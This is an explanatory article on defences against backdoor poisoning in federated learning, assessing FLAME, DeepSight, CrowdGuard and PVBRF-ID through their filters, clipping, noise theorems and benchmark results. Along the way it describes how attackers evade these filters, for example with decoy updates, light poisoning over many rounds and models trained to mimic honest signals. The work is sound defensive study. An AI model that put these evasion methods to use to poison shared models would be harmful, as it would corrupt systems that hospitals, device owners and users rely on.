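The filter failed in a similar way in one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, which had 80 malicious clients among 200. Each attacker poisoned a random 5% to 20% of its data, so that the malicious models filled the gap between honest and strongly poisoned ones. The paper reports a "true-positive rate" of 5.68% and a "true-negative rate" of 33.33%, but its formulas actually calculate precision and negative predictive value. The percentages therefore correspond to about 88 rejected updates, only 5 of them malicious, and about 112 accepted updates, about 75 of them malicious. This means the filter rejected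 more than two thirds of the honest clients and accepted nearly all the attackers.

Adding clipping and noise to the filter cut backdoor success in this test from 100% to 0%, with clean accuracy at 100%. This is the best evidence in the paper that a second defence can make up for a failed filter. The test is less informative about what is lost by rejecting honest clients, because the clients held portions of the same device type's traffic. The remaining clients' data probably covered everything the model could have learned from the rejected ones.

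Nguyen and colleagues chose to keep the majority cluster rather than split updates into two groups and reject the smaller, as the earlier defence Auror does with k-means. Splitting always produces two groups, so it rejects some honest clients even when nobody is attacking. FLAME can accept every client if all the updates form one dense cluster, but in the worst case it can also reject almost half.

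Attackers can also use decoys to exploit a defence that sorts updates into a fixed number of groups. If some malicious clients send random updates far from all the others, k-means may put these decoys in one group and all other updates, including the backdoored ones, in the other. FLAME treats every model outside the main cluster as an outlier, however many kinds of outlier there are. In a test with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious, the attackers split themselves among one, two, four or eight backdoors. The reported percentages imply that the filter rejected all 40 attackers and only 2 of the 60 honest clients.

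Later defences have kept the rule despite its errors. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) uses the same minimum cluster size and acknowledges that malicious models may remain in the accepted cluster. *FedSurrogate* (2026) notes that the rejected group often contains honest clients.

### The noise theorem

The theoretical argument for the noise comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for hiding one person's data in the result of a calculation. A randomised training method $M$ meets the standard if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one element and any set $E$ of possible models,

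$$\Pr[M(D_1) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2) \in E] + \delta.$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, one element of the data hardly affects which model training produces. Nguyen and colleagues take $D_1$ to be clean data and $D_2$ to be poisoned data, so if training produces nearly the same models from both, the poison has had little effect. Under their theorem, a model with noise of the size given above is "backdoor-free". But they define a backdoor-free model as one with enough differential privacy, and the theorem includes no threshold for $\varepsilon$.

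The guarantee is weak unless $\varepsilon$ is small. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a change in the data can make an outcome at most about 11% more likely, apart from $\delta$. FLAME's experiments used $\varepsilon$ values of 395 for intrusion detection, 3,705 for images and 4,191 for word prediction. Since $e^{395}$ is more than $10^{171}$, even the smallest of these would allow poisoned data to make a model almost certain when it would otherwise have had almost no chance of being produced.

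The formula for $\lambda$ does not hold at such values either. In *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, Balle and Wang (2018) note that its proof covers only $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, and they show that it cannot be extended to large $\varepsilon$. For large $\varepsilon$, the standard deviation of the noise must be at least $1/\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ times the sensitivity (the furthest that changing one element can move the result). FLAME uses the clipping limit $S$ as an estimate of the sensitivity, so at $\varepsilon = 395$ the noise would have to be at least $0.036\,S$, but FLAME adds only $0.01\,S$.

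This estimate may be too pessimistic, because one clipped update moves an average of many updates by much less than $S$. But a valid proof would also have to cover dozens of attackers acting over many rounds, as well as the filter, whose decisions about other clients can change when one update changes.

A second theorem explains why filtering and clipping should reduce the noise needed. It states that backdoored models with an unusual direction or a great length have a high sensitivity, so removing or shortening them leaves less for the noise to hide. The proof covers only linear models, whose output is

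$$f(w,x) = w \cdot x = \lVert w \rVert\,\lVert x \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the parameters and the input. In such a model, changing the length of $w$ or its angle to $x$ directly changes the output. Neural networks are not linear, and Nguyen and colleagues call a proof for them an open problem even when all the data are in one place.

They instead tested the idea on a neural network, an intrusion detector with 100 clients per round, 40 of them malicious. They tried three noise levels, each with and without the other steps. Each cell gives backdoor success, then clean accuracy.

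| Noise $\sigma$ | Noise only | Filter and noise | Filter, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

Noise alone removed the backdoor only at a level that nearly halved clean accuracy. With filtering and clipping, a tenth of that noise was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%. The test supports the claim that the three steps work better together but does not show that noise was necessary after filtering, because Nguyen and colleagues did not include a run without noise.

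A valid guarantee from differential privacy is possible, but it is much weaker. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, consider a model's average prediction over many training runs. Let $p_1$ be the average probability that it gives its preferred answer and $p_2$ the probability of the runner-up. They prove that the preferred answer stays the same, whatever the attackers do, if their number is below

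$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{p_1(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{p_2(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}.$$

In a system with 200 clients that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the best setting was $\varepsilon \approx 0.63$, which gave 97% clean accuracy and a guarantee against at most about 4 malicious clients. With more skewed data, the guarantee covered fewer attackers. At FLAME's smallest value, $\varepsilon = 395$, $K$ is below 1 however confident the model is, so the formula cannot guarantee protection from even one attacker, and the support for FLAME's noise comes from experiments.

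### FLAME's results in 2022

Nguyen and colleagues presented FLAME at the USENIX Security conference in August 2022. They tested it on word prediction, image classification and intrusion detection, using four backdoor attacks. In constrain-and-scale, the attacker trains its model to stay close to honest ones and then adjusts its length. The distributed attack splits one trigger among several malicious clients. The edge-case attack uses rare inputs as triggers, and the PGD attack keeps the malicious model within a set distance of the global model. Each arrow in the table leads from the result with no defence to the result with FLAME.

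| Attack | Task | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | Word prediction | 100% → 0% | 22.6% → 22.3% |
| Constrain-and-scale | CIFAR-10 images | 81.9% → 0% | 89.8% → 91.9% |
| Constrain-and-scale | Intrusion detection | 100% → 0% | 100% → 99.8% |
| Distributed | CIFAR-10 images | 93.8% → 3.2% | 57.4% → 76.2% |
| Edge-case | CIFAR-10 images | 42.8% → 4.0% | 84.3% → 79.3% |
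| PGD | CIFAR-10 images | 56.1% → 0.5% | 68.8% → 65.1% |

FLAME reduced backdoor success to 4% or less in every test. The paper reports that clean accuracy dropped by less than 0.4% in all experiments, but its own figures show drops of 5.0 percentage points under the edge-case attack and 3.7 under PGD. A Byzantine attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 46.7% without a defence, but only to 91.3% with FLAME.

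The filter mainly improves clean accuracy. A defence that used only clipping and noise also reduced backdoor success on CIFAR-10 to 0%, but its accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 91.9% for FLAME. Performance also depends on how the steps are combined. When Nguyen and colleagues used k-means with a fixed clipping limit and fixed noise, backdoor success was still 51.9% and accuracy was only 60.2%.

The filter's decisions were less impressive than the final models. Under the constrain-and-scale attack, its precision was 22.2% for word prediction, 23.8% for images and 59.5% for intrusion detection. The filter discarded about 3.5 honest updates for every malicious one in word prediction, and about 3.2 in image classification. Negative predictive value was 100% for word prediction and intrusion detection, so no malicious update reached the clipping and noise steps in those two tests. It was 86.2%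 for images, so some malicious updates passed the filter and the later steps had to weaken their backdoors.

Nguyen and colleagues also varied how much the clients' data differed. On CIFAR-10 with very skewed data, the filter no longer identified the malicious models, yet backdoor success stayed at 0%. Clean accuracy was 91.0% even when each client held images of only one class. But they measured this in a single round near the end of training, when rejecting honest clients has little effect because the model has already learned from them. A model trained under these conditions from the start could lose much more accuracy.

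Nguyen and colleagues' test without attackers did cover training from the start. In intrusion detection for six types of device, FLAME needed an average of 1.67 more rounds, and at most 4 more, to reach 99% of the accuracy achieved without a defence. Other researchers' tests were less favourable. In the 12,000-round experiment by Wang and colleagues, the backdoor eventually succeeded despite FLAME, and in tests by Ben Ghali and colleagues, FLAME's accuracy collapsed on handwritten digits. In an extended version of their paper, Nguyen and colleagues dispute two other claims to have bypassed FLAME, one of which came from a test that left out clipping and noise.

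### What clipping and noise cost when the filter fails

*PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer measure of the downside, because its filter missed the backdoor completely. The paper did not test FLAME, but its system also filters updates first and can then apply clipping and noise. The system trains an intrusion detector for oilfield networks, where wellheads and pipeline stations keep their traffic data on site.

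The experiments simulated ten sites by dividing public data among them using a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha = 0.5$. A small neural network with 2,319 parameters classified network traffic as normal or as one of 14 types of attack. Each experiment ran for 30 training rounds and was repeated with ten random seeds. In the backdoor tests, two sites added a trigger to half of their attack traffic and relabelled that half as normal.

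Each site splits its update into two random-looking shares and sends them to two separate servers, so neither server can read the update alone. The servers also hold 1,500 clean examples and use them to calculate an update of their own, $r$. They accept a site's update $u$ if

$$\lVert u \rVert \le 3.5\,\lVert r \rVert \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(u, r) \ge -0.3.$$

The second condition tolerates updates that point slightly away from $r$, because honest sites with unusual traffic can produce them.

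Aljumaily and colleagues measured performance on ordinary traffic by macro-F1. For each class, precision $P$ is the share of traffic with that predicted label that really belongs to the class, and recall $R$ is the share of the class's traffic that the model finds. The F1 score combines them, and macro-F1 is the plain average over all classes:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} F_1^{(c)}.$$

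A rare type of attack therefore counts as much as normal traffic in macro-F1. About 45% of the data was normal, so a model that labelled everything normal would have an accuracy of about 45% but a macro-F1 of only about 0.04.

| Defence | Backdoor success | Clean macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 1.000 | 0.708 |
| Filter and clipping | 0.993 | 0.697 |
| Filter, clipping and noise (0.5) | 0.992 | 0.696 |
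| The same with a limit on each parameter | 0.411 | 0.689 |
| The same with noise 1 | 0.150 | 0.680 |
| The same with noise 2 | 0.091 | 0.615 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.054 | 0.690 |

The filter had no effect on the backdoor, and clipping to the length of $r$ did little, because the malicious updates were short and pointed in much the same direction as $r$. When the attackers multiplied their updates by three, clipping reduced backdoor success from 0.872 to 0.048.

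With clipping and noise together, backdoor success was still 0.992. It fell, first to 0.411, only when the servers also limited each parameter of the merged update according to how much the same parameter changed in $r$. With this limit in place, more noise weakened the backdoor further. Aljumaily and colleagues did not test the limit without noise, so their results do not show how much of the drop to 0.411 came from the noise.

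The last increase in noise lowered macro-F1 the most. At noise level 1, the model still missed about one in seven attacks that carried the trigger, and macro-F1 had fallen by 0.028. Doubling the noise lowered backdoor success by another 0.059 and macro-F1 by another 0.065. The values of $\varepsilon$ were 113, 41 and 17 at the three noise levels, all far below FLAME's. Aljumaily and colleagues nevertheless consider them too large for a meaningful guarantee and present the noise only as a heuristic.

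Trimmed mean did better than any of these combinations. For each parameter, it discarded the three highest and three lowest of the ten values and averaged the other four. Because there were only two attackers, this discarded every value outside the honest range. Aljumaily and colleagues do not explain why trimmed mean did better, but the position of the trigger is a likely reason. They placed it on the three input features that were least useful for classifying traffic. Honest sites probably changed the parameters connected to those features very little, so the attackers' changes stood out and trimming removed them. A filter that compares whole updates by length and direction can easily miss a change in so few parameters.

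This advantage depends on the attack and on the number of attackers. Trimming three values from each end leaves one behind if four malicious values fall at the same end, and small coordinated shifts like those of Baruch and colleagues can survive trimming. Trimming also requires the server to read individual updates, which the two-server system avoids.

Clipping had a smaller downside and was more useful against a Byzantine attack. Three of the ten sites sent harmful updates that stayed just inside the filter's limits. The filter never rejected these updates, but it still helped because the attackers had to make them less harmful to stay within those limits. Macro-F1 was 0.046 under plain averaging, 0.571 with the filter, and 0.641 with both the filter and clipping.

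A stricter filter would mainly have hurt honest sites. In runs without attackers, the servers rejected 0.9% of honest updates when the length limit was 3.5 times the length of $r$, and 43.5% when it was 1.5 times. At the tighter limit, they accepted 82.4% of updates from the third of sites with the most typical traffic, but only 33.7% from the third with the most unusual traffic. Multi-Krum showed a similar gap, accepting 93.5% and 40.7% respectively. Since the backdoored updates were short, tightening the length limit would probably have excluded many unusual honest sites before it excluded the attackers.

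## DeepSight (2022): sparing honest clients with unusual data

Krum and FLAME's filter reject updates that are far from the majority, so they can reject an honest client with rare data. DeepSight, which Rieger and colleagues published in January 2022, instead estimates from each update which labels the client trained on and in what proportions. It looks for updates trained mostly on very few labels, because an attacker who wants a strong backdoor has to train on the same label many times. An honest client with unusual but varied data should therefore pass.

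### Requirements

Rieger and colleagues set three requirements for a defence:

- Backdoor success must be no higher than it would be without an attack.
- Training must not suffer, so clean accuracy must be as high as without a defence.
- The defence must run without manual tuning, validation data or advance knowledge, such as the usual length of honest updates.

In a test on CIFAR-10 images, an unattacked model gave the attacker's answer for 11.2% of the trigger images. An edge-case attack, which uses rare images as triggers, raised this to 53.1%. DeepSight reduced it to 7.1%, which meets the first requirement.

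*DeepSight* lists high precision separately, among its design challenges, as a safeguard against excluding honest clients. The list does not require the filter to catch every malicious update, a requirement *FL-CLEANER* added later. DeepSight can miss poisoned updates and still meet all three requirements if the global model does not learn the backdoor.

### Estimating a client's labels from its update

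The last layer of a classifier has one neuron for each possible label, so a word predictor with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 50,000. Each training example changes the neuron for its correct label more than the others, so the neurons that changed most belong to the most frequent labels in the client's data.

DeepSight measures the change in neuron $i$ by adding up the absolute changes in its bias $b_i$ and its incoming weights $w_{i,h}$. It then squares this "energy" and divides by the total for all $P$ neurons:

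$$E_i = |\Delta b_i| + \sum_h |\Delta w_{i,h}|, \qquad C_i = \frac{E_i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{P} E_j^2}.$$

The values $C_i$ are called normalised update energies, or NEUPs. If an attacker multiplies its update by ten, every energy grows tenfold and the division cancels the change, so scaling cannot hide the mix of labels.

A measurement called Threshold Exceedings reduces the NEUPs to one number, which is roughly the number of labels that played a substantial part in training:

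$$TE = \text{number of neurons with } C_i > \max\!\left(0.01, \tfrac{1}{P}\right) \cdot \max_j C_j.$$

The server labels an update suspicious if its count is no more than half the median count for the round. For a digit recogniser with ten answers, the cut-off is a tenth of the largest NEUP. Because NEUPs are based on squared energies, a digit counts if its energy is more than about 32% of the largest energy. An honest client with energies between 4 and 10 has a count of ten. An attacker with an energy of 10 for its chosen digit, 4 for one other and 2 for the remaining eight has a count of two. If the median is ten, the boundary is five, so the server labels the attacker's update suspicious.

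Division Differences, or DDifs, come from the model's predictions. Frequent training on one answer makes a model slightly more likely to give that answer to any input, even a meaningless one. The server can therefore do without real data. It feeds $N = 20{,}000$ random inputs $s_m$ to the client's model $w_k$ and to the global model $w_t$, and compares the probabilities $p_i$ that they give to each answer:

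$$\text{DDif}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} \frac{p_i(w_k, s_m)}{p_i(w_t, s_m)}.$$

A DDif of 3 for "delicious" means the client's training tripled the word's probability on average. Two clients with similar data should have similar DDifs, whatever the random inputs are.

### Clustering and voting

Labels from the Threshold Exceedings alone would be unreliable, so DeepSight also considers how it labelled similar updates. To find similar updates, the server runs the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN five times: once on the NEUPs, three times on DDifs from different random inputs, and once on the angles between the updates to the last layer's biases.

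In each run, two updates have a distance of 0 if they fall in the same cluster and 1 otherwise. The server averages the three DDif distances into one, then averages that with the distances from the NEUPs and the angles. If two updates share a cluster by angle and by NEUPs but in only one of the three DDif runs, their combined distance is $(0 + 0 + 2/3)/3$, or about 0.22. The server then runs HDBSCAN on the combined distances to produce the final clusters. An attacker who imitates honest clients on one measurement still has to account for the other two.

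The server then rejects every cluster in which a third or more of the updates are suspicious. In a cluster of nine, it accepts all nine updates if two are suspicious and rejects all nine if three are. Rieger and colleagues set the threshold below one half because they expected the labelling to miss poisoned updates more often than it wrongly flags honest ones. Unlike FLAME, DeepSight does not require an accepted cluster to contain a majority of clients, so a small group with unusual data can pass and the server can accept every client's update.

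The server clips accepted updates to the median length, as in FLAME, but adds no noise. In the last round it averages each cluster separately, including the rejected ones, and sends each client the model for its own cluster. This is meant to keep any backdoor that got past the filter within the attackers' cluster, provided the clustering has separated attackers from honest clients.

The definition of Threshold Exceedings limits DeepSight's protection for unusual clients. For the honest client from the introduction who has only sevens, the gradient for seven at the start of training is nine times as large as the gradient for any other digit. The other energies are therefore about 11% of the largest, well below the 32% needed to count. The client's count is one, so its update is labelled suspicious unless most clients are almost as specialised. If several such clients form their own cluster,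 the vote does not help them, because they are all labelled suspicious.

Rieger and colleagues ran a test in which each client's data had only one label. This lowered the median count for the whole round, and DeepSight rejected no clients, honest or malicious. The test did not cover a few single-label clients among many with varied data, where DeepSight would be most likely to reject an honest client.

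### Comparison with earlier defences

Rieger and colleagues compared DeepSight with earlier defences on two tasks. One was word prediction on Reddit posts, where 10 of 100 clients were malicious and the attack began after 5,000 honest rounds. The other was intrusion detection for a smart weather station, where 25 of 100 clients were malicious and half of each attacker's data was poisoned. The attackers used constrain-and-scale in both tasks, as in the tests of FLAME.

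| Defence | Words: backdoor success | Words: precision | Words: negative predictive value | Intrusion: backdoor success | Intrusion: precision | Intrusion: negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 100% | 9.1% | 0% | 100% | 24.2% | 0% |
| Auror | 100% | – | 90.0% | 100% | 0% | 70.2% |
| FoolsGold | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 32.7% | 84.4% |
| FLGuard | 0% | 20.4% | 100% | 0% | 59.5% | 100% |
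| DeepSight | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

FLGuard, an earlier version of FLAME, stopped the backdoor in word prediction with a precision of 20.4%. This is consistent with 49 rejected updates, 10 from malicious clients and 39 from honest ones, so FLGuard rejected the updates of 43% of the honest clients. In intrusion detection, its precision is consistent with 42 rejected updates, 17 of them from honest clients.

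Krum keeps only one update. Its negative predictive value of zero means that this update was poisoned. The 99 updates it rejected included those from the other nine attackers, which gives a precision of 9.1%. Auror, which splits updates into two groups, rejected none in word prediction, so its precision there is undefined. In intrusion detection, its figures are consistent with 16 rejected updates, all from honest clients.

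FoolsGold matched DeepSight on word prediction but failed on intrusion detection. FoolsGold gives little weight to updates that resemble one another, on the assumption that only colluding attackers send similar ones. This assumption suits word prediction, because Reddit users write about different things, but not intrusion detection, where weather stations of the same model produce nearly the same traffic. DeepSight was the only defence in the comparison that identified every client correctly on both tasks.

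Clean accuracy fell less than one might expect from the number of clients rejected. In word prediction, accuracy was 21.7% under FLGuard and 22.6% under DeepSight, the same as without an attack. That test began after 5,000 honest rounds, so a run without attackers that started from a random model showed the effect more clearly. In that run, Krum stalled at about 60% accuracy, while DeepSight was slightly slower than plain averaging but soon reached a similar level.

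Across 24 types of household device, the filter's average precision was 99.7%. Backdoor success was 0% for every device, although in three cases the backdoor had also failed without a defence. Clean accuracy averaged 96.5%, compared with 97.2% under attack without a defence. For one smart light bulb, it was 83.7% instead of 100%, even though the filter had rejected no honest client. Something other than wrongful rejection, perhaps clipping, must have caused that loss, so a defence can reduce accuracy even when its filter rejects no honest clients.

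### The attacker's dilemma

DeepSight's filter needs to catch only the malicious updates that would still be harmful after clipping and averaging, because the attacker faces what Rieger and colleagues call the adversary's dilemma. Training heavily on the backdoor produces an update with concentrated labels, which the filter should reject. If the attacker trains lightly to avoid the filter, the honest updates should dilute the backdoor. Scaling up the update would restore its influence, but clipping prevents that.

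Rieger and colleagues varied the poisoned share of each attacker's data from 5% to 100%, with 25 attackers among 100 clients. At 5%, the filter caught none of the attackers. At both 8% and 10%, it missed 6 of the 25. The backdoor success rate was 0% throughout, and the filter never rejected an honest client.

The run at 5% is good evidence that a defence can work without detecting any attackers. The filter did nothing, so the protection came from clipping and dilution. Tests on three types of device, including the weather station, are consistent with this. Clipping alone stopped backdoors at low poisoned shares but not at high ones, and an attacker needed a poisoned share of at least about 20% to have much effect against it.

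In a more detailed test, the attackers tried to plant different numbers of backdoors at once. Each backdoor was meant to hide one phase of an infection by Mirai, a program that takes over household devices. Adding backdoors makes the training data more varied, which helps the attackers avoid the filter, but it also makes the backdoors harder for the model to learn. The table gives backdoor success after ten rounds, averaged over nine types of device.

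| Backdoors at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 80.3% | 48.2% | 41.7% | 43.9% |
| Clipping alone | 87.5% | 56.2% | 31.2% | 13.9% | 11.5% |
| Filter alone | 0% | 7.4% | 41.5% | 30.4% | 42.9% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

The filter was almost sufficient against one or two backdoors and nearly useless against thirteen, where clipping accounted for most of the reduction in backdoor success. Against three backdoors, neither measure did well alone, but together they reduced backdoor success to 0.6%. If each had removed a fixed fraction of the backdoor independently of the other, about 27% would have remained. The filter may have failed on some devices and clipping on others, which an average over nine devices would hide. Alternatively, a backdoor may need a minimum amount of poison to work, and two partial reductions could together bring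 the amount below that level.

Attackers who knew how DeepSight worked did no better in the paper's own tests. When they left the last layer unchanged to keep signs of the backdoor out of their NEUPs, they could not train the backdoor, even with 100,000 passes over their data. When they trained their models to imitate honest DDifs, they evaded that measurement, but DeepSight's other measurements made up for it. In a further test, 80 of 200 clients poisoned varying shares of their data, an attack that had led FLAME's filter to reject most honest clients and accept nearly all the attackers. DeepSight accepted 19 of the 80 attackers and rejected no honest clients, and backdoor success was 0%.

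Light poisoning may do more harm over a longer period. Most of these tests lasted about ten or twenty rounds. Honest clients rarely have examples with the trigger, so their updates dilute a backdoor without actively undoing it, and an attacker can add a little more each round. In the 12,000-round experiment by Wang and colleagues, 3% of clients eventually planted a backdoor despite clipping. The evidence for the dilemma is therefore much stronger for short attacks than for long ones.

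### Tests by other researchers

DeepSight did much worse in an independent benchmark. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made 10% of all clients malicious, selected clients at random and ran the attack for 300 rounds after the model's main training. Each round included 10 of 100 clients on CIFAR-10 and 30 clients on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters from 3,550 writers. Each attacker poisoned 20 of every 64 training examples, or 31%, which should have been enough for the filter to detect.

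Besides the distributed and edge-case attacks, the benchmark included a fixed-pattern attack, which adds the same small patch to every image. It also included A3FL and IBA, which both repeatedly adjust the trigger to suit the current global model. Precision and recall cover only rounds with at least one attacker, and each arrow goes from the result with plain averaging to the result with DeepSight.

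| Attack | CIFAR-10: precision | CIFAR-10: recall | CIFAR-10: backdoor success | FEMNIST: precision | FEMNIST: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 6.7% | 10.4% | 58.2% → 68.2% | 58.1% | 93.7% |
| Distributed | 11.4% | 16.6% | 37.8% → 24.3% | 59.8% | 93.7% |
| Edge-case | 5.4% | 7.7% | 46.6% → 49.7% | 38.0% | 56.7% |
| A3FL | 1.3% | 2.7% | 96.9% → 96.9% | 56.5% | 93.7% |
| IBA | 1.2% | 1.2% | 100% → 100% | 7.8% | 31.4% |

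On CIFAR-10 the filter was worse at telling attackers from honest clients than rejecting updates at random, which would have had a precision of about 15% if the figures pool all rounds with an attacker. The dilemma also failed here, because the filter missed most of the attackers and clipping did not stop their backdoors. On FEMNIST recall was high against three of the five attacks, but even against those three, about four in ten rejected updates were honest.

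The number of possible answers may explain part of the difference. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the Threshold Exceedings can only range from one to ten, and an honest client with skewed data may have a count as low as an attacker's. FEMNIST has 62 classes, and the word predictor in the original tests had 50,000 words. FEMNIST rounds also had three times as many updates, so the clustering had more data.

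The original paper's results suggest the same weakness. In its main CIFAR-10 test, with 20 attackers among 100 clients, precision is undefined and negative predictive value is 80%, which means the filter rejected nobody. Backdoor success was still 0%, so clipping and dilution stopped the attack without the filter.

*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) tested DeepSight with 6 attackers among 20 clients, using three image datasets, three attacks, and both IID and non-IID data. DeepSight also rejected nobody in these tests, so its recall and false-positive rate were both zero in every case. FLAME caught at least 96% of the attackers in the same tests but rejected about 40% of honest updates under the two backdoor attacks.

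This result is weaker evidence against DeepSight than it looks, because Bouchiha and Blanc used their own version of the defence. Their description covers the clustering but does not mention the Threshold Exceedings, which the original uses to decide whether an update is suspicious. Dao and colleagues found that another reimplementation, in the code for an attack called 3DFed, calculates DeepSight's cluster distances incorrectly, which makes the defence much easier to beat. A small number of classes cannot fully explain the result, since one of the three datasets has 43 kinds of traffic sign.

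Dao and colleagues also tested DeepSight without an attack and found that it rejected 25.6% of honest updates, compared with 39.3% for FLAME. Clean accuracy was 73.7%, about one percentage point below plain averaging, so most of the excluded clients were probably replaceable. However, average accuracy over all test images does not show whether the model became worse for the rejected clients.

### Precision when attackers are rare

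All of these tests made at least a tenth of the clients malicious, and precision falls when attackers are rarer. If $a$ is the malicious share of updates, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{Ra}{Ra + F(1-a)}.$$

The table applies this to a filter that catches every attacker and wrongly rejects 5% of honest updates.

| Malicious share | Precision | Honest updates rejected per malicious one |
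|---|---|---|
| 25% | 87% | 0.15 |
| 10% | 69% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 17% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 50 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 500 |

Which row applies depends on how many clients an attacker can realistically control. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues put the limit for large phone systems at about 0.1% if the attacker only tampers with data and 0.01% if it takes over devices and alters their updates. Earlier work on Byzantine attacks had assumed 20% to 50%. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of them.

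The argument is mainly about cost. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break into them, or rent a large network of hijacked devices. They would also have to avoid detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Anyone with that much access could make more money by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at an app company might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but could probably also take over the server, in which case no filter would help.

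These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, since nobody has counted real attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues were also concerned with Byzantine attacks, though hijacking a phone costs the same whatever its update is made to do. Even a tiny share of attackers can do harm in a backdoor attack. In the experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 8 attackers among 80,000 participants, or 0.01%, made a backdoor work half the time.

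An attacker who can create fake clients could plausibly control a higher share of the total. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, put hijacked clients below 1% of the total but say fake ones can exceed 10%. They assume that a hijacked device costs $1 and that only one in a hundred has the right app, so 100 hijacked clients cost $10,000, compared with $100 for 100 fake ones. Large services such as Google's keyboard and Apple's Siri have protections against fake clients, but smaller systems that rely on other companies' software may not.

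Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, consider 1% to 10% realistic, with the server choosing clients at random. They assumed this for their experiments and did not measure it. They also checked 14 federated learning platforms and found that 11 have no defence against poisoning and the other three offer Krum.

In a small group of institutions, even one attacker is a substantial share of the clients. One compromised hospital among 20 is 5%, which gives a precision of 51% in the example above. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such attacks unlikely, because the members have contracts with one another and professional staff to maintain their software.

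In a large phone system, most rounds would have no attacker. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and the server picks 100 per round, about 90% of rounds contain only honest clients. Over 1,000 rounds, the server would receive about 100 malicious updates, and a filter with a 5% false-positive rate would reject about 5,000 honest ones.

DeepSight's perfect precision in the comparison table may not hold under these conditions. Finding no wrongful rejections among 90 honest clients is compatible with a false-positive rate of about 3%, even if each client's result is independent. At a malicious share of 0.1%, that rate would reduce precision to about 3%. For half of all rejections to be correct at that malicious share, the false-positive rate could be at most about 0.1%. Supporting such a claim would require a test with about 3,000 honest updates and no wrongful rejections.

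## CrowdGuard (2022): clients test one another's models

DeepSight feeds random inputs to the clients' models because its server has no real data. Random inputs can show that a model favours one answer, but not how it behaves on photographs or medical scans. The clients do have real data, so in CrowdGuard, a later defence by Rieger and colleagues, each client runs the other clients' models on its own data and reports the ones that look poisoned. The server combines these reports and rejects the suspect models before averaging the rest.

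Honest clients are unlikely to have examples with the trigger, and a backdoored model gives normal answers on everything else. CrowdGuard therefore uses the models' internal outputs. A neural network processes an input in a series of layers, and only the last one produces the answer. Rieger and colleagues expect a backdoor to change the output of at least some earlier, "hidden" layers, even on ordinary images that the model still classifies correctly.

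### Privacy as a requirement

CrowdGuard has three requirements:

- On inputs with the trigger, the global model must give the same answers as it would without the attack.
- When nobody attacks, it must give the same answers as a model trained by plain averaging.
- Neither the server nor other clients may learn private data from a client's update.

The first two are similar to DeepSight's requirements, but the third is new. An update can reveal whether a particular record was in the training data or which labels a client holds, and some attacks can reconstruct the inputs. Averaging hides each client's contribution among the others, but a filter has to work before averaging, when the risk is greatest.

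Secure aggregation removes this risk by hiding the individual updates. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 1, 2 and 9. A and B agree on 50, A and C on 20, and B and C on 70. They send

$$1+50+20=71, \qquad 2-50+70=22, \qquad 9-20-70=-81.$$

The server adds these up and gets 12, the correct total, but three updates of 4 would give the same total. A filter would need to examine the 9, which the server cannot see.

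Letting clients test the models makes the privacy problem worse, because every client then receives everyone else's model. CrowdGuard therefore needs special hardware on both the server and the clients.

### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

A secure enclave is a protected area in a processor where a program can run without the rest of the machine, including the operating system, being able to read its data. Remote attestation lets another machine verify that the enclave is genuine and which program it is running. A round of CrowdGuard has five steps:

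1. The clients and the server verify one another's enclaves, and each client loads its data into its own enclave.
2. Each client trains a model and sends it, encrypted, to the server's enclave.
3. The server's enclave sends all the models to the clients' enclaves.
4. Each client's enclave tests the models and returns a vote on each one.
5. The server's enclave combines the votes, averages the accepted models and releases the result.

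The clients verify the server's enclave because a dishonest server could send them specially designed models and use the votes to learn about their data. Attestation does not make the votes trustworthy, though, because a malicious client can load misleading data into a genuine enclave to influence its votes.

Privacy depends on the enclaves being secure, which Rieger and colleagues assume. Researchers have extracted data from enclaves through side channels, such as patterns in how a program uses memory. Rieger and colleagues argue that these leaks, at less than 100 bytes per second, are too slow to steal a whole model. But an encryption key can be as short as 32 bytes and could leak within seconds. Rieger and colleagues cite countermeasures against key theft but do not test them.

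### How a client finds suspicious models

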